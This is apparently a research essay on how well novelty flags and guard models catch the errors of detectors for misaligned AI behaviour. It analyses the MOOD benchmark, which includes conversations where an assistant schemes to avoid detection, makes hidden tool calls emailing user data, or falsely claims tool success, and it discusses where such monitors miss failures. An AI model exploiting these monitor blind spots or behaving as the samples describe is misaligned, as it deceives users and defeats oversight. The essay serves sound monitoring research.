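Dario and colleagues also tested an alarm meant to track errors directly, which fires when the detector's internal features fall outside the range seen in correct detections during training. On unaltered images it was the better alarm, flagging 20% of errors and 8% of correct verdicts. Under strong noise it flagged only 6% of errors and 46% of correct verdicts. An alarm based on the detector's own activations may fail under the same conditions as the detector.

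### Scoring alarms on errors instead of novelty

Many studies of novelty detection would count the alarms on foggy images as successes because the images were unusual. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues argued that researchers should instead score any alarm on whether it catches an error by the classifier, as a few earlier teams had done.

Their main evidence comes from 54 scenarios. In the typical test, the simulated perfect novelty alarm described earlier missed more than 7% of the errors, even on unseen classes. Those errors occurred on familiar images, so a better novelty score would not have caught them.

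They then compared six real alarms, first on detecting novelty and then on detecting errors, and the rankings differed. An alarm called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training data, was clearly the most likely to catch errors, but the novelty results did not show this advantage. A developer who chose a flag using a novelty benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

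In a smaller example, Guerin and colleagues tested two alarms alongside an image classifier, using ordinary and brightness-altered photographs. One alarm used the classifier's own features. It fired on 23% of the classifier's errors and 23% of its correct verdicts (calculated from their figures), so it was no better than a random alarm at picking out errors. The other used features from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. It was much better at spotting the altered photographs but only modestly better at picking out errors, firing on 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct verdicts.

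### What an alarm costs

Whether 81 needless alarms matter more than 36 unflagged errors depends on what each one costs. Suppose that reviewing a case costs one unit, that the reviewer always corrects a wrong verdict, and that every error nobody reviews costs $k$ units. A developer who reviews all flagged cases then pays

$$\text{cost}=(\text{flagged cases})+k\times(\text{unflagged errors}).$$

For all four invented groups, this is $200+50k$. Reviewing a random half of the 400 cases also takes 200 reviews and leaves 50 errors on average, so the flag does no better than random selection for any value of $k$.

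With $k=5$, the costs of the possible strategies are:

| Strategy | All four groups | Familiar and visible accuracy loss | Harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Review everything | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Review a random half | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| Review flagged cases | 450 | 165 | 285 |

Following the flag saves money on the familiar and visible accuracy loss groups, but costs more than ignoring it on the harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss groups.

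These numbers arise because reviewing a case with error probability $p$ adds a loss of 1 and prevents an average loss of $pk$, so review is worthwhile if $p>1/k$. The flag can improve on reviewing everything or nothing only if $1/k$ lies between the error rates on unflagged and flagged cases. For the familiar and visible accuracy loss groups, those rates are 13% and 37%, so the flag is useful when $k$ is between about 2.7 and 7.7. For all four groups together, both rates are 25%, so no value of $k$ makes it useful.

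Knowing which groups lose accuracy would help much more than the flag. With $k=5$, if a developer could identify the two groups with accuracy loss and review only those, the total across all four groups would be 300, compared with 450 using the flag.

For serious misalignment, $k$ might be in the thousands. The rule would then require reviewing everything, which isn't feasible for a widely used model. In practice the number of reviews is probably fixed in advance, so the fair test is whether the flag finds more errors than the same number of randomly chosen reviews would.

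The model doesn't account for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch only half, the benefit of each review halves. Missed sabotage and false accusations may also need different values of $k$.

The harm an alarm does also depends on what happens after it fires, as Guerin and colleagues showed with a simulated car. An alarm monitored the car's pedestrian detector and stopped the car for the rest of the run whenever it fired. It performed well image by image, catching about 76% of the detector's errors and firing on 9% of its correct verdicts. But over the driving runs, it prevented half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the driving time. In another of their tests, a needless alarm could itself cause harm by rejecting a safe landing site for a drone when the drone had nowhere better to land.

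A penalty of one unit per alarm is reasonable if the alarm only leads someone to read a transcript. The penalty could be far higher if the alarm stops an AI agent halfway through changing a database.

### Choosing the threshold without knowing the failure

All these counts depend on the flag's threshold, and a developer may not find a good one even when the error AUROC is high. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 combinations of image dataset, network and alarm, each against nine kinds of difficult input. They compared thresholds tuned on ordinary data alone with thresholds tuned on ordinary data plus the kind of input being tested, the other eight kinds, or all nine.

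Tuning worked best when it used the same kind of input as the test, but a developer facing an unknown failure can't do that. So researchers who tune a flag's threshold on the held-out model organisms will report better results than a developer should expect.

Adding the eight other kinds as a substitute didn't help overall. The best thresholds tuned on ordinary data alone did at least as well. Dang and colleagues suggest that such a varied collection spreads the scores of both errors and correct verdicts too widely to show where the threshold should go.

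The measure used to tune the alarm's threshold can also cause problems. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors flagged. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold made the alarm reject every test case. This can happen when most of the tuning cases are errors, because an alarm that always fires then gets a high F1 score (0.89 if 80% of the cases are errors). They avoided this by balancing the tuning data or by using the geometric mean of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct verdicts left alone. That mean is zero for an alarm that always fires.

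### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues' MOOD benchmark, from May 2026, comes closest to testing these questions on misaligned language models. Existing guard models were trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another rated how harmful the replies actually were.

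They then tested the guards on seven kinds of misaligned conversation absent from the training set. Three are familiar from other safety research: jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests), insecure code and extreme flattery. In the scheming set, the assistant writes out a malicious plan and a way to avoid detection. In the controlling set, it nudges the user towards self-destructive choices. The last two sets involve software tools. In one, the assistant typically claims that a failed call succeeded or invents a tool it doesn't have. In the other, it makes secret calls, for example emailing the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is a prime number.

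Feng and colleagues checked for leaks by having a language model search the training conversations for each set's defining feature. For most sets, it found matches in under 1.5% of the conversations, but it found them in 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling advice. They attributed most of the matches to the model's mistakes.

They combined the guard's score with a novelty score by adding them:

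$$S_{\text{combined}}=S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}.$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so no new failure influenced the choice. For every method, they set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

The table shows the share of misaligned conversations caught by a guard based on the model Gemma 2 9B, alone and with Mahalanobis distance added. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the fall in misses as a share of the guard's original misses.

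| Test set | Conversations | Guard alone | Guard with Mahalanobis distance | Net share of guard misses newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% | 34% |
| Controlling | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% | 29% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 17% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% | 8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 2% |
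| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2% |

The shares are net because the combined alarm has its own threshold, so it may miss some conversations that the guard caught on its own. The published totals don't show how many.

The average share caught rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes an eighth set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard already caught 90.8%. Over the seven new sets alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The improvement appeared with all six base models Feng and colleagues tried, ranging from 2.6 to 7.6 points. With both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity added, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without them.

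But the combination still missed more than 97% of the conversations on insecure code and missing tools. If a real model had failed in these ways, its developer would have had almost no warning.

The choice of denominator affects which failures the novelty score seems to help with most. Feng and colleagues looked at the relative change in recall and concluded that Mahalanobis distance helps most with conversations whose activations lie far from the line between familiar safe and familiar unsafe ones. With the 32-billion-parameter guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement. On the controlling set, which lies close to that line, recall rose from 86.3% to 92.5%, a relative improvement of about 7%. But combining the guard with Mahalanobis distance removed 45% of the guard's misses on the controlling set and only 3% of those on insecure code. The share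 of misses removed is the better measure for a developer who wants to know how many misses remain.

Two other results in the paper make the 6-point average gain look less reliable. First, Feng and colleagues tried six ways of extracting activations for Mahalanobis distance, and five of them gave gains of only 0.5 to 1.8 points. They have a plausible reason to prefer the sixth, which uses the last token of the trained guard, because the guard learns to make its decision there. But if they chose it because of its results on these test sets, the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

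The other concerns a simpler way to catch more. Relaxing the guard's own threshold, so that 2% of familiar safe conversations trigger an alarm, raised its average from 38.8% to 44.1% without any novelty score. That is nearly as good as adding Mahalanobis distance at 1%, though it doubles the alarms on ordinary conversations. With both at 2%, the combination was well ahead, at 56.3%. (The appendix table with these figures gives 43.1% for the combination at 1%, not 44.8%, so they may contain a mistake.)

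### Alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure harmless alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone raised no alarms on them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it raised alarms on 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data for the distance cut the rate to 7.6%, while the average share of misaligned conversations caught stayed at 44.8%.

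How much these alarms matter depends on how often harmless but unusual conversations occur. The last column of the next table is calculated from the published figures, assuming that these conversations are 100 times as common as new kinds of misaligned conversation and that they all trigger alarms at the same rate as the Swahili ones.

| Score added to the guard | Misaligned conversations caught, average of seven new sets | Alarms on safe Swahili | Needless alarms per extra catch |
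|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 0.0% | – |
| Prompted uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% | about 40 |
| Perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% | about 220 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% | about 1,450 |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% | about 1,240 |
| Mahalanobis distance with 20 Swahili conversations | about 38% | 7.6% | about 110 |

Prompted uncertainty comes from asking a language model how sure it is about whether a conversation is aligned. It adds the least, but it raises few needless alarms for each extra catch. The 1.1% is only five or six conversations, so the true figure could be quite different. Perplexity provides most of the gain that Mahalanobis distance does, with about a ninth of the Swahili alarms, though it made the guard slightly worse on both sets involving tools.

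At 1,450 needless alarms per extra catch, Mahalanobis distance would be worth adding only if missing a misaligned conversation were at least 1,450 times as bad as having to review a conversation. Missing catastrophic sabotage might be that bad, but missing flattery surely wouldn't be.

### What MOOD leaves unmeasured

MOOD scores the combined alarm on whether it catches misaligned conversations, which doesn't show whether the novelty score predicts the guard's errors. To test that, one would give the novelty score its own threshold and compare how often it flags conversations the guard misclassified with how often it flags those the guard classified correctly.

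The published results can't supply these counts. The appendix has no results for Mahalanobis distance or perplexity alone. It does include prompted uncertainty alone, which caught 10.3% of misaligned conversations on average, but that figure doesn't separate the guard's misses from its catches. Since Feng and colleagues released their code and data, someone could probably work out the missing counts fairly easily. (They would also allow a comparison of whole test sets, for example by rank correlation.)

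The new misaligned sets also have no harmless counterparts, and this gap is harder to fill. MOOD includes insecure code and dishonest tool calls, but no matching sets of secure code or honest tool calls. An alarm on a dishonest tool call might be a response to the dishonesty or just to the tool call, in which case it would go off on honest calls too. This is a concern because, in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance detected the unusual mode of operation about as well when the answer stayed the same as when it changed.

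### Can developers train harmless novelty away?

Feng and colleagues respond to the problem of harmless alarms by saying that developers can check unusual conversations and add the harmless ones to the training data, so that they no longer count as new. The Swahili result supports this in a limited way, since adding twenty examples removed more than nine tenths of the alarms without lowering the average share caught on the other sets.

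However, the 20 examples changed only the reference data for the novelty score and left the guard unchanged. The guard's lack of false alarms on safe Swahili conversations might mean that it can classify Swahili correctly, or that it labels everything in Swahili safe. MOOD has no misaligned Swahili conversations, so its results can't distinguish these two explanations. If the guard does label everything safe, the novelty alarms were a correct warning that its Swahili verdicts are uninformative, and adding the 20 examples removed that warning.

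Because Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations, adding Swahili conversations to the reference data could also make the flag miss other cases. Suppose 10,000 reference cases have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction in activation space, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction, so they score 100. Adding 20 of them to the reference data raises the standard deviation to about 4.6, which lowers their score to about 22. It also lowers the score of any other case along that line, on either side of the mean. A misaligned conversation 40 units away would drop from 40 to about 9. With a threshold of 25, the flag would catch it before the change and miss it afterwards. The seven misaligned sets showed no such loss on average, but the flag might still miss a failure that lies in the same direction as the Swahili conversations.

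Guérin and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that widened the range of what the alarm treated as normal. When the researchers left misclassified images out of the reference data, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision. The effect is small, but it suggests adding a new case to the reference data only if the detector judged it correctly.

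That precaution wouldn't have helped with Swahili, though, because the guard classified all 500 safe conversations correctly, so all would have passed the check. A developer also needs to see the detector's classifications of misaligned examples of the new kind.

Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. For each of the seven sets, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the other six along with the original data. These guards caught an average of 51.8% of failures in the held-out set, compared with 31.3% for the original guard and 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance. Much of this gain probably comes from similarities between the sets, such as the two that involve tools. The added training did little for insecure code, where the guard still caught only 1.9%.

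Feng and colleagues could test the reply directly with little effort by machine-translating the familiar unsafe conversations into Swahili, as they did with the safe ones. The guard catches 90.8% of the unsafe conversations in English. If it catches about as many in Swahili, the novelty is harmless and adding the 20 examples is justified. If it misses most of them, the developer should train the guard on Swahili first and leave the alarms on until then.

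## Does the flag fire more in the groups where accuracy falls most?

A developer with a new model to monitor has to decide whether to trust the misalignment detector on that model at all. For this decision, the flag needs to fire more often on the models and environments where the detector has lost the most accuracy, but it doesn't need to pick out individual errors.

A flag can pick out individual errors without showing which groups have lower accuracy, and vice versa. If it gives every transcript from a model the same score, it can't separate the detector's errors from its correct verdicts on that model, but the score may still indicate that the detector is less accurate there overall. Now suppose a detector makes 10 errors on 100 cases from one model and 40 errors on 100 cases from another, and the flag fires on 10 errors from each model and on no correct verdicts. Its firing rate is 10%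 for both models, so the rate doesn't show that accuracy is 30 points lower on the second.

### Two numbers for each group

The group-level comparison uses only two numbers from each test group $g$: the firing rate $f_g$, which is the share of the group's cases that the flag fires on, and the detector's accuracy loss $\ell_g$. The flag's and the detector's thresholds stay fixed across groups. The loss should be measured in balanced accuracy unless all the groups have the same share of misaligned cases.

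The Pearson correlation measures how closely the groups follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_g (f_g-\bar f)(\ell_g-\bar \ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (f_g-\bar f)^2\;\sum_g(\ell_g-\bar \ell)^2}}.$$

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the groups with more alarms are also the groups with more loss. If there are no ties among $n$ groups, it simplifies to

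$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_g d_g^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_g$ is the difference between a group's two ranks.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why they prefer Spearman to $R^2$ in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark of methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy. For a straight-line fit, $R^2$ is the square of Pearson. In one of their examples, a few classifiers with very low accuracy raised $R^2$ to 0.91, although Spearman was only 0.48. In another, $R^2$ was 0.88 even though the predictions ranked the classifiers almost exactly backwards.

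Neither correlation shows how much accuracy goes with a given rise in alarms. The slope of the fitted line does:

$$b=\frac{\sum_g (f_g-\bar f)(\ell_g-\bar \ell)}{\sum_g (f_g-\bar f)^2}.$$

*CaliPPer* (2026), which studies models that predict molecular binding, reports a slope for a similar reason: two models can have similar correlations but lose accuracy at different rates. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example from novelty detection in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted images into eight levels of difference in content from the training images and measured how well various scores detected each level. The correlation between level and AUROC was 0.98 for a nearest-neighbour score and 0.91 for GradNorm, but AUROC rose by 6.6 points per level for the nearest-neighbour score and only 1.3 for GradNorm.

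The four invented groups have these values, if the detector was 90% accurate on its validation data:

| Test group | Firing rate | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 0 points |
| Harmless novelty | 90% | 0 points |
| Visible accuracy loss | 90% | 30 points |
| Silent accuracy loss | 10% | 30 points |

Over all four groups, both correlations and the slope are 0. With only the familiar group and the visible accuracy loss group, the correlation would be 1. With only the harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss groups, it would be −1. These two values are meaningless because a straight line passes through any two points. Adding the harmless novelty group to the familiar and visible accuracy loss groups lowers the Pearson correlation from 1 to 0.5.

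A stricter test is to predict the loss in a group that wasn't used to fit the line. This means leaving out one group, fitting the line to the others, and using the left-out group's firing rate to predict its loss. The test repeats this for every group and averages the sizes of the errors. The simplest baseline for comparison ignores the flag and predicts the average loss of the other groups. With the four invented groups, the line is wrong by 30 points every time and the baseline by only 20, so a developer would forecast accuracy better without this flag.

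### Misses and new catches in MOOD

Feng and colleagues didn't publish firing rates for a separate novelty flag, but their figures allow a related calculation. For each of MOOD's seven misaligned sets, the table compares the guard model's miss rate with the net share of those misses it caught after Mahalanobis distance was added to its score. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Test set | Guard's miss rate | Rank | Net share of misses newly caught | Rank |
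|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 17.3% | 1 | 29% | 6 |
| Extreme flattery | 50.1% | 2 | 8% | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 53.7% | 3 | 34% | 7 |
| Scheming | 62.9% | 4 | 17% | 5 |
| Hidden tool calls | 97.2% | 5 | 6% | 3 |
| Missing tools | 99.4% | 6 | 2.1% | 2 |
| Insecure code | 100% | 7 | 1.8% | 1 |

The squared rank differences sum to 102, so Spearman's correlation is $1-612/336$, or about −0.82. The novelty score recovered the smallest share of misses where the guard missed the most. Using perplexity instead of Mahalanobis distance also gives −0.82. With Mahalanobis distance, the other five base models give values between about −0.7 and −0.9.

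These calculations use published totals from only seven sets, two of which involve similar failures with tools. The result also depends heavily on the measure of improvement. The guard's miss rate has a Spearman correlation of −0.46 with the gain in recall in percentage points, but +0.96 with the relative gain in recall, which Feng and colleagues used. The signs differ because relative gain divides by the guard's original recall, which raises the correlation because recall is lower where the miss rate is higher. The share of misses caught divides by the miss rate instead, which lowers the correlation.

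The combined score may also obscure a novelty flag that would work separately. Feng and colleagues found that activations for insecure code and for the tool sets lay far from those of familiar conversations, which suggests that a separate flag might fire on them often. But the combined alarm adds the novelty score to the guard's score, so if the guard rates a piece of insecure code as very safe, its low score can cancel out a high novelty score. The −0.82 is therefore evidence against adding the two scores together, and perhaps weaker evidence against novelty flags in general.

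### Easy to detect, or harmful?

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how detectable a change in CT scanner settings is with how much it harms the accuracy of models that predict the course of head and neck cancer from the scans. They trained 16 models, one for each combination of four outcomes (such as death, or the cancer's spread to distant parts of the body) and four scanner settings (such as exposure time). They tested each model on 100 patients scanned with the familiar setting and 100 scanned with a different one. They measured accuracy with the C-index, roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose event comes first.

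Their own novelty score, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average in each time interval. Across the 16 combinations, the fall in C-index had a Pearson correlation of 0.258 and a Spearman correlation of 0.050 with HazardDev's AUROC for detecting the change of scanner setting. The positive Pearson correlation depends on a single combination, which had both the largest fall and the highest AUROC. Without it, the Pearson correlation is about −0.08 and the Spearman correlation −0.15 (calculated from the published tables).

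Two of the models predicted whether the cancer would return in nearby lymph nodes. A change in slice thickness cut the C-index by 0.163, but HazardDev detected it with an AUROC of only 0.52, close to chance. A change in pixel spacing was easier to detect, at 0.61, but cut the C-index by just 0.027. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had this outcome, or about six in a test set of 100, so the measured falls are imprecise. HazardDev was also a weak detector throughout, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.65, and a better score might track the falls in C-index more closely.

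Strong detectors can have the same problem. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two unfamiliar hospitals. At one hospital, the Mahalanobis distance from the reference images was about 130 times its normal level, and the classifier's AUROC fell by about 0.25. At the other, the distance was about 270 times normal, and the AUROC rose slightly. Two hospitals are too few for a meaningful correlation here too, but the example shows that a shift can be harmless even when it is about twice as large as a harmful one.

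Nguyen and colleagues provide results for more groups. They tested models for tabular data on 14 shifted datasets and report how often 15 existing signals and their own method raised an alarm on batches of 128 cases. Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm on every batch of census data, where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, but on only 18% of batches of bird photographs, where accuracy had fallen by 11.6 points. Over all 14 datasets, the Spearman correlation between its alarm rate and the accuracy loss is about 0 (calculated from their table). The correlation is 0.46 for an alarm based on the model's confidence in its own answers and 0.49 for the better version of their own method, though they tuned that method's learning rate using known shifted data.

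A short calculation explains how detectability and harm can come apart. Let $M$ be the set of cases that the detector gets wrong, $P(M)$ the share of validation cases in that set, and $Q(M)$ the share of a new group's cases in it. Then

$$\text{accuracy loss}=Q(M)-P(M).$$

Accuracy changes only when a shift moves cases into or out of $M$, but a novelty score can respond to any difference between the new group and the validation data. Suppose half of the validation conversations are about medicine and half are about law, and the detector is wrong on 10% of each. A new group of only these medical conversations is easy to tell apart from the validation data, but the detector is just as accurate on it. Now suppose the detector misses every lie by omission, and such lies make up 2% of the validation data and 32% of a new group. If nothing else changes, accuracy falls by about 30 points. A flag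 that scores one case at a time may not fire, because each of those lies resembles something in the validation data. Nguyen and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no monitor based on a model's internal features can track harm perfectly.

The calculation assumes that identical inputs always have the same right answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models give the same denial, but only one is lying, so the assumption fails for any detector that reads only transcripts. Accuracy could fall with no change in the transcripts, and a flag that reads only transcripts would not fire more often.

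In some fields, distance tracks the drop in accuracy well. *TabMF* (2026) learns a numerical summary of whole datasets. Over nine prediction tasks, the distance between the summaries of familiar and shifted data had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the accuracy drop. *No Epoch Like the Present*, a 2026 study of climate models, found mostly positive but weaker correlations between shift and error, with Spearman values from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on the region, season and variable. A high correlation on one collection of shifts therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation on another, so a study of misalignment detectors has to measure the correlation on its own shifts.

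### Estimating accuracy without labels

A novelty flag should also be compared with methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled cases. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence, which needs only the classifier's confidence in each verdict on the new cases. If a detector was right on 90% of its validation cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If 62% of the cases in a new group exceed it, the estimated accuracy for that group is 62% and the estimated loss is 28 points. This is much like measuring a flag's firing rate, with low confidence in place of high novelty, so running it alongside a flag would take almost no extra work.

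Guan and Zhou tried an even simpler measure, the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5. It fell at the hospital where accuracy fell and rose at the hospital where accuracy held up, so it ranked the two hospitals correctly, unlike Mahalanobis distance.

Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible classifiers. They sample many classifiers from that range, measure how often each disagrees with the main classifier on a batch, and keep the highest rate. They raise an alarm if this rate is higher than the rates for 90% of familiar batches.

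They tested the method on newly collected photographs meant to imitate an existing dataset, on which classifiers are known to be less accurate. With batches of 50, it raised an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 4% for a variant of Mahalanobis distance. On hospital records from later years, where accuracy barely changed, it rarely raised one. But its results can vary widely between runs. On heart disease data, the detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

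Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test, with ten estimation methods, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 classifiers. For each dataset, they ranked the classifiers by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy and calculated the Spearman correlation. Here are three of the datasets, with average thresholded confidence and a method based on agreement between classifiers:

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
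|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays from the worst-served subgroup (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods worked very well on artificial corruptions but much less reliably on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions. The three datasets built around a neglected subgroup were among the hardest. Yu and colleagues suggest that classifiers are confidently wrong on these datasets. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which nearly all blond people are women learns to treat being male as evidence against blond hair and confidently misclassifies blond men.

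Lie detectors may have the same weakness. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests suggest that some probes treat following instructions as a sign of honesty. Such a probe could confidently classify a lie as honest when the model was instructed to tell it, so confidence would stay high while accuracy collapsed. A novelty flag would be most valuable in this situation, provided that it fired.

The ODP-Bench correlations compare many classifiers on one dataset, but a developer needs to compare many groups for one detector. None of these tests involved misalignment detectors. A fair test would be to predict the loss of accuracy in each left-out group separately from the flag's firing rate, from thresholded confidence, and from the average loss in the other groups, then compare the errors. It should report overestimates and underestimates of accuracy separately, because overestimating a detector's accuracy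 is more dangerous. *ODD* (2025), a method based on disagreement, reports the average error separately for shifts where it overestimated accuracy.

### Redrawing the reference data

A group's firing rate also depends on which reference cases the developer happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this for image data by resampling the original reference set with replacement 200 times and recalculating each case's novelty score each time. They call the standard deviation of a case's scores its verdict instability, where "verdict" means the flag's decision that a case is new, not the detector's decision.

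Their main score is the distance from a case to the mean of the nearest class of reference cases. Each redraw shifts that mean slightly, and the distance changes mostly through the part of the shift that lies along the line to the case. Leaving out a smaller term in their formula, the instability is therefore about

$$T\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the class along that line and $n$ is the number of reference cases in the class. In a skin lesion dataset, $n$ ranged from 80 to 4,693, so for the same spread, scores measured against the rarest class would be nearly eight times as unstable as those measured against the commonest.

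If the score is roughly normally distributed across redraws, the chance that a redraw reverses the flag's decision is $\Phi(-|s-t|/T)$, where $s$ is the score, $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a case one unit from the threshold, that chance is about 2% if $T$ is 0.5 and 31% if $T$ is 2. Quadrupling the reference data would halve $T$, which would reduce the chance from 31% to 16% in the second case.

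Setting aside the cases with the highest Mahalanobis scores left the remaining decisions 3% to 13% more unstable, on average across three datasets, than setting aside cases at random. Very unusual images tended to lie in directions where the reference classes vary little, so their scores hardly changed between redraws. Lee and Kang stress that stability doesn't imply correctness. A flag could fail to fire on a group in every redraw even if the detector was wrong on most of that group's cases.

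Redrawing the reference data can change a group's firing rate more than the chance of a single case crossing the threshold suggests. All the cases in a group share the same reference data, so if they lie in a similar direction and close to the threshold, one redraw can push many of them across it together. A careful study would recalculate the flag's threshold, the firing rates and the correlation for each redrawn reference set.

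Redrawing can't reveal the effect of a kind of case that never appears in the reference data. For example, redrawing from MOOD's original English conversations could never have produced one in Swahili.

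## Does the flag add anything to the detector's own confidence?

A detector's score already gives some warning of its errors, because a verdict is less certain when the score is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 5, scores of 5.1 and 9 both lead to the verdict "misaligned", but a slightly different transcript could easily have reversed the verdict at 5.1. The distance between the score and the threshold, called the margin, takes only a subtraction to compute. A novelty flag needs reference data and a second score, so it is worth adding only if it catches errors that the margin misses.

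Confidence is a hard baseline to beat, as Bernhardt and colleagues found on familiar medical images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested a wider range of failures in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023) and found that the classifier's probability for its own answer performed best overall.

The margin can mislead if the threshold is strict, though. Suppose a detector outputs an accurate probability of misalignment, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.9 to avoid false accusations. A score of 0.91 is close to the threshold, but the accusation is wrong only 9% of the time, whereas a score of 0.5 is much farther away and the verdict "honest" is wrong half the time. A fair baseline should therefore model how the error rate depends on the margin separately for accusations and clearances.

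### Where each signal fails

Confidence fails to predict errors when the detector gives a wrong verdict with high confidence on an unfamiliar case. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, so a case can be far from all the validation data in every other direction without changing its score. Haralambiev's Fanatic was instead extreme along the probe's own direction, scoring so far on the honest side that the margin would have made the wrong verdict look exceptionally safe.

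A novelty flag misses likely errors on cases that are familiar but ambiguous. Suppose the validation data contain many replies that leave out an inconvenient detail, some to deceive and some just to be brief. The flag would not mark another such reply as novel, but the detector's score would be near the threshold, showing that its verdict is little better than a guess. Neither the flag nor the detector's confidence helps when a verdict is confident but wrong and the case looks familiar.

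The margin also predicts errors better when scores have shifted than when the ranking has been lost. In the earlier example with a threshold of 5, every score dropped by 5, leaving misaligned cases at 1 to 4 and honest ones at −4 to −1. The detector clears all eight, and its four errors are closer to the threshold than its four correct verdicts, so the margin separates the two groups perfectly. In the example where the ranking was lost, the margin's error AUROC is 0.5.

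But the margin can't show that a whole group has shifted. In the validation group, the margins also run from 1 to 4, although every verdict there is correct. Pooling the two groups lowers the margin's error AUROC from 1 to 0.67. Combining the margin with a novelty score that was higher throughout the shifted group could bring the AUROC back to 1.

### How to test for added value

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a formal condition for a second signal to be redundant. Their second signal was whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the image changes slightly, but the reasoning also applies to novelty. Write $s$ for the detector's score and $n$ for the novelty score. Novelty adds nothing if

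$$P(\text{error}\mid s,n)=P(\text{error}\mid s).$$

If this holds, no combination of the two can have a higher error AUROC than the best predictor based on $s$ alone.

An invented example shows the difference between predicting errors and adding information. A detector judges 100 familiar cases, 20 of them near its threshold, and 100 novel cases, 80 of them near its threshold. In version A, it is wrong on 40% of the verdicts near the threshold and 5% of the confident ones, whether the case is familiar or novel. Version B is the same except that the detector is wrong on 10 of its 20 confident verdicts on novel cases, instead of 1.

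| Version | Signal used | Error AUROC | AUGRC | Error rate at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Novelty | 0.65 | 0.086 | 12% |
| A | Confidence | 0.75 | 0.069 | 5% |
| A | Both | 0.75 | 0.069 | 5% |
| B | Novelty | 0.69 | 0.098 | 12% |
| B | Confidence | 0.66 | 0.103 | 14% |
| B | Both | 0.74 | 0.089 | 5% |

In version A, novelty predicts errors fairly well by itself, but only because more of the novel cases fall near the threshold, which the detector's confidence already reflects. In version B, novelty identifies confident verdicts that are often wrong, which confidence cannot do.

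A study can test for this as follows:

1. Fix the detector, its threshold and the novelty score.
2. On separate labelled cases, fit a logistic regression that predicts errors from the margin and the verdict.
3. Fit another regression on the same cases with the novelty score added.
4. Apply both regressions, unchanged, to held-out test groups and compare their results.

With $m$ for the margin and $v=1$ for an accusation (0 for a clearance), the larger model is

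$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_0+\beta_1m+\beta_2v+\beta_3mv+\beta_4n.$$

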